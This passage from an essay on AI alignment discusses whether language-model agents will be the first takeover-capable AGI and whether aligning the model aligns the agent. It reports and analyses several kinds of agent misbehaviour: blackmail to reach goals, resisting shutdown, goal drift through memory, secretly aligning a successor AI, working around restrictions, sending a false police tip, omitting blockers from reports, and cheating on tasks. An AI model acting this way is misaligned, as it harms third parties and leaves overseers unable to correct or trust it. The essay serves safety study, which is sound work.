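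He used to say language models would plateau, but he withdrew the word in a February 2026 interview because chess programs haven't plateaued either, and nobody expects them to run a company. He now claims that language models have certain shortcomings that will never go away, and that these show most in areas that no book covers and for which no company has commissioned training data. In the same interview, nine months before the Riemann proof, he also conceded, a little reluctantly, that the models can do more than he would have guessed if forced to predict in advance.

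Even if Byrnes is right about those shortcomings, Herd may still be right about which kind of AI comes first. The alternative Byrnes has in mind would have to be built before language model agents become capable enough, with or without those flaws. No working prototype of it has appeared, while thousands of researchers with an enormous amount of funding are improving the agents.

The blogger Scott Alexander argues against taking comfort in the need for a new approach. He says AI companies are content to make existing models bigger because that still works. If it stopped working, they would all start looking for a replacement at once, and they would probably find one if it exists. This is a good reply to anyone who expects a long delay, but it doesn't support Herd's 60%, because in Alexander's scenario language models stall and something else takes over, which would make Byrnes right.

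Language models may also do the searching for better algorithms. One commenter on eggsyntax's 2024 post thought the most likely short route to AGI was that the models would become good enough to do this and find a design better than their own, which would then take over the search. Such a search could produce brain-like AGI. Herd's definition leaves open whether that AGI would count as a rival, since a machine that learned like a person but spent its first month reading the internet would arguably also be "substantially trained on human language".

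A language model agent that could invent brain-like AGI and secretly align it to itself would, by Herd's definition, be the first takeover-capable AGI, even if the system it invented was plainly a different kind of AI. Another kind of AI could be first only if people invented it before the agents were good enough to help much, or if the agents did the work while people understood it well enough to catch any tampering.

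## Whether aligning the model also aligns the agent

In his reply to Biddulph, Herd guessed that researchers did so little work on the agentic part because they thought aligning the model should help a lot with aligning any agent built on it. He called this reasonable, but he was still "surprised and a little confused" by the neglect.

There are good reasons to think that aligning the model also aligns the agent. Every plan an agent makes and nearly every action it takes begins as output from the model. Scaffolding can remind the model of a goal or give it a tool, but it has no aims of its own. A model that refuses to help a user commit fraud should also refuse when its own plan calls for fraud. And since o1, developers have moved much of the planning and error-checking from scaffolding into training, so less of the agent lies outside the model. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential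 catastrophe* makes the stronger claim that these agents lower the risk of losing control of AGI, because they store their goals in words that people can read, and people can predict their behavior by ascribing beliefs and desires to them.

Herd accepts much of this, but he disagrees about what aligning the model fails to cover. On his author page, he says that people can probably align such agents until they are about as autonomous and competent as a human, "but then it gets really dicey". He suspects that alignment researchers should help build these humanlike agents, because other kinds of AGI would not think in English and seem much harder to align. He hasn't started doing so because too few people have criticized the idea carefully enough for him to rule out wishful thinking.

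### Studying what already exists

Campbell Hutcheson, another commenter, thought the neglect arose because researchers study what earlier thinkers predicted, or what already exists and is easy to examine. Few people had expected language models to lead to AGI, so there was no tradition of thinking about advanced ones, and in March 2025 there were no systems of interacting agents to examine. He expected attention to shift in about a year, when such systems began to appear.

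Herd agreed that it would shift. But he replied that if agents could lead to AGI soon, waiting a year might waste a third to a fifth of the time left. He then edited his comment to say that this was unfair, because many of the people who might work on agents would otherwise be aligning models, which also helps. His fraction implies that he thought three to five years remained, ending between March 2028 and March 2030. He still worried that researchers who studied only what they had observed would barely start thinking about takeover-capable AGI before somebody could build it.

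Hutcheson was right about the shift and roughly right about its timing. By September 2025 researchers had published experiments in which models acting as agents used blackmail to complete an assigned goal. By late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and the security startup Gray Swan were reporting on how agents behave when they have tools and a task.

But researchers studied what existing agents already do, as his explanation predicts. When Herd wrote *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* in September 2025, he looked for experiments on what happens when a model reasons at length about its own goals, but found none that tested this directly. The closest, by Lucassen and colleagues in 2024, tested whether models of GPT-4's generation could move sensibly from a subgoal back to the larger goal behind it. In June 2026, Herd and his co-authors still listed realistic studies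 of goal change among the projects they hoped someone would take on.

### What an agent adds

Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (May 2025) lists four goals that developers already train chat models toward: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. An agent gets further goals from its developer's prompts and its user's request, and it also sets subgoals for itself. Herd counts seven sources of goals in such agents and expects them to compete.

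Even one apparently safe goal can cause trouble in a system that pursues it for long enough. Suppose an agent's strongest goal is to carry out the last instruction it received, which was to fetch coffee. It then has a reason to resist any new instruction that would stop it from fetching the coffee. Herd's best fix was to make following the *next* instruction the main goal and the coffee secondary. But a shut-down agent can't follow the next instruction either, so developers would have to rank obeying a shutdown order above both. The resulting list felt to him like "a clumsy hack", but he thought it might work because current models can already rank several goals fairly well.

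Memory lets an agent's interpretation of its goals change. A chat model without memory loses any strange conclusion about its instructions when the chat ends, but an agent can save the conclusion and act on it later. In April 2025 Herd compared this to a child who learns that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent trained to be helpful and harmless to people might similarly conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs. It would then apply that training very differently, even though nobody had changed it. Developers can't simply block this kind of learning, because an agent also has to remember useful things, such as which folder the reports go in, and no clear line separates the two.

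Memory could make a rare failure affect much more of an agent's work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reaches a dangerous conclusion about its goals in one task out of 10,000. Without memory, the conclusion affects only that task. Now suppose that agents sharing a memory do 1,000 tasks a day, and that the first agent to reach the conclusion stores it and it then affects all their later work. The chance that this happens within 30 days is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. The model is equally well aligned in both cases. The calculation assumes that nobody checks the memory and that later experience doesn't correct it, so a safeguard would have to act on the memory.

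An agent may reach conclusions about its own goals because asking what a subgoal is for is a useful habit with no obvious stopping point. Herd's September post imagines SuperClaude, an agent roughly as capable as a smart, focused person, which starts out helpful, harmless and honest. After sorting product reviews into real and fake, SuperClaude asks itself why it was doing that. It wanted to evaluate the product, because the user asked it to. Usually it will then hand over the results, but sooner or later it may ask why it does what users ask.

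The agent might decide that being helpful really is its goal, or that harmlessness matters most and requires forcing people to be safe. Herd worries that when an agent considers how its values would apply if it ran the world, that situation is far from anything in its training, and nobody knows how the training will generalize to it. Ordinary training on tasks gives only limited protection. It penalizes a model for abandoning its goal halfway through, but the penalties become rarer as the model does this less often, so Herd expects the training to be just strong enough for the situations that came up in it.

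People who start out kind usually remain kind after thinking about their values. Herd attributes this partly to brain mechanisms for empathy and social reward, which language models lack. His evidence that models would behave differently is weak. He points to versions of ChatGPT that claimed, after long conversations, to be conscious and to want to survive, but those conversations were not careful reasoning about goals. He also questioned Claude Opus 4.1 about its goals in a single long session. The model could follow all the arguments but needed a lot of prodding. It also showed some interest in preventing its future self from reinterpreting its goals, so reflection might protect a good goal as well as undermine it. In the small survey of safety researchers, eight of nine expected agents that keep learning to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected significant drift.

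In *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (June 2026), Herd and his co-authors list reflection as one of three ways an agent's goals could change after its release. They link it to what the researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its existing values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care mainly about maximizing welfare. Developers may even ask for such reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them.

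Second, the agent's job could act as training that nobody designed. A company can choose its training tasks carefully, but an agent that learns at work learns whatever the work rewards. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent might too. Finally, goals could spread between agents that share a memory or weight updates. A goal of gaining long-term influence would be especially likely to spread, because an agent that had it would have a reason to pass it on. The three could combine if an agent picked up a bad habit at work, turned it into a principle on reflection and left the principle in a shared memory.

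The best evidence of change after release concerns forgetting, a much simpler process. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that a model's safety training sits in the same weights as its other abilities, so new learning can overwrite it. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, report that further training often weakens safety behaviour even when the data are harmless. The examples that changed the weights most did the most damage. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, also attribute models' loss of safety to forgetting when the models are adapted to a customer's task, and they use methods from continual learning to preserve safety.

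These results are evidence against the view that aligning the model once is enough, but only for agents whose weights change. An agent that learns by keeping notes still has its original safety training. Both kinds of agent are hard to test in advance. Chan notes in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many evaluation and alignment methods assume a single model that stays the same. A tester can invent months of memories for an agent, but reproducing the chain of events that would have led to them is much harder.

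### System 2 alignment

Herd proposes keeping agents aligned with the same slow, deliberate thinking that makes them capable, an approach he calls System 2 alignment. He expects developers to adopt much of it even if they care little about takeover, because an agent that thinks before it acts also wastes less money and embarrasses its owner less often.

One part is deliberation, in which the model reasons about whether an action fits its rules. OpenAI announced a version of this in December 2024. It had a model write answers with the relevant safety rules in its prompts, then trained the model on those answers with the rules removed, so that it would learn to recall the rules by itself. In a second stage, another model scored its responses by how well they followed the rules. In one example, a user hid a forbidden request in a cipher, and o1 concluded in its reasoning that its rules did not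 allow it to answer.

Review is a separate check before the agent acts, changes its memory or adopts a new subgoal. Herd would give this job to a different model or a fresh copy of the same one, since a model that has reasoned its way to a plan will probably approve it. The reviewer could reject a new belief about who counts as a person before the agent stored it, and could check more important decisions more thoroughly. Thought management means periodically checking whether the current line of thought is worth pursuing. It could stop an agent from spending hundreds of dollars looking for the best nearby restaurant or getting sidetracked by questions about its own autonomy.

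All of this relies on a reasonably well-aligned model. A fresh copy can catch a mistake that developed over a long task, but it will probably share any fault the model had from the start. So Herd's remedy supplements model alignment but can't replace it.

Herd has never said that this approach will work, and when he set it out in early 2025, he could not guess the odds. By September he thought the approach might delay dangerous reasoning but probably would not prevent it indefinitely, because developers in a hurry would cut corners and make mistakes. He saw a deeper difficulty in trying to build an agent that could reason brilliantly about everything except itself, which he compared to a dike that was bound to burst. He has since become somewhat more optimistic about aligning models that keep learning, but is still not very optimistic.

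### How agents behaved in 2026

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) gives an example of scaffolding correcting a model's behavior. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces. But in two tests they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

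The same model can therefore be more candid in one agent than in another, which is evidence against the idea that aligning the model is enough to align the agent. But failing to mention a missing file is a small lapse, and a few instructions fixed it. We can't tell from this whether instructions would still work on an agent that had spent months forming its own view of what they meant.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic judged the impact minimal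 but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

A chat model with the same tendencies could not have sent the tip itself, so these cases are a good reason to test the whole agent. They are weaker evidence for Herd's particular fears, because nothing in the account suggests that Claude had learned new goals while working or reasoned its way into them. An excessive drive to finish the task would explain most of the cases, and better training of the model might reduce that drive.

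The best recent evidence for concentrating on the model comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which measures how often agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Even the two Gemini models, which come from the same company, differed almost eightfold. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal to an agent's honesty. But these figures only compare models. Measuring how much the rest of the agent matters would require running the same model with different scaffolding, and then again after it had accumulated a long memory.

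### Extrapolating from current models

It is unclear whether any of these results would carry over to an AGI. Herd had argued that AGI built on language models would probably still be somewhat vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, because every new model so far had been. In May 2025 a commenter told him that he was "massively overanchored on current AI technology". The commenter argued that an AGI could do research by itself, outplay clever opponents and correct its own biases, so the flaws of systems without those abilities are little evidence about it. He compared Herd's reasoning to bad science fiction that makes AI coldly logical and unable to understand emotion because people expect that of computer programs.

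The commenter did not deny that the first takeover-capable AGI might be built on a language model. Herd conceded that an AGI that understood itself better might not have the jailbreak problem, but said it still might, because an advanced language model would be generating its thoughts. He defended his general approach by arguing that assuming a likely kind of AGI lets researchers work out much more specific problems, which is worth doing if the assumption is probably right. He wrote that whether the benefit outweighs the risk of error depends on the case.

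The objection weakens the optimists' case at least as much. Current models behave well, but they also remember little and seldom question their goals, and their good behaviour may depend on those limits. Jeremy Gillen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once thought that language models were safe because they merely simulated text, and that a little fine-tuning would not change this much. In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, he now calls that view wrong and blames it partly on his trying too hard to learn from the best technology of the time.

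Herd had similarly hoped to keep the model itself almost free of goals and let the scaffolding supply them, so that people could choose an agent's goals by writing them down. His intuitions shifted after long conversations with Gillen, and he gave up that hope. He now expects developers to train models to pursue goals over longer and longer tasks, because customers want the work done. Aligning the model would then shape more of what the agent does, but the model would be less like the chat models whose good behaviour made alignment look manageable.
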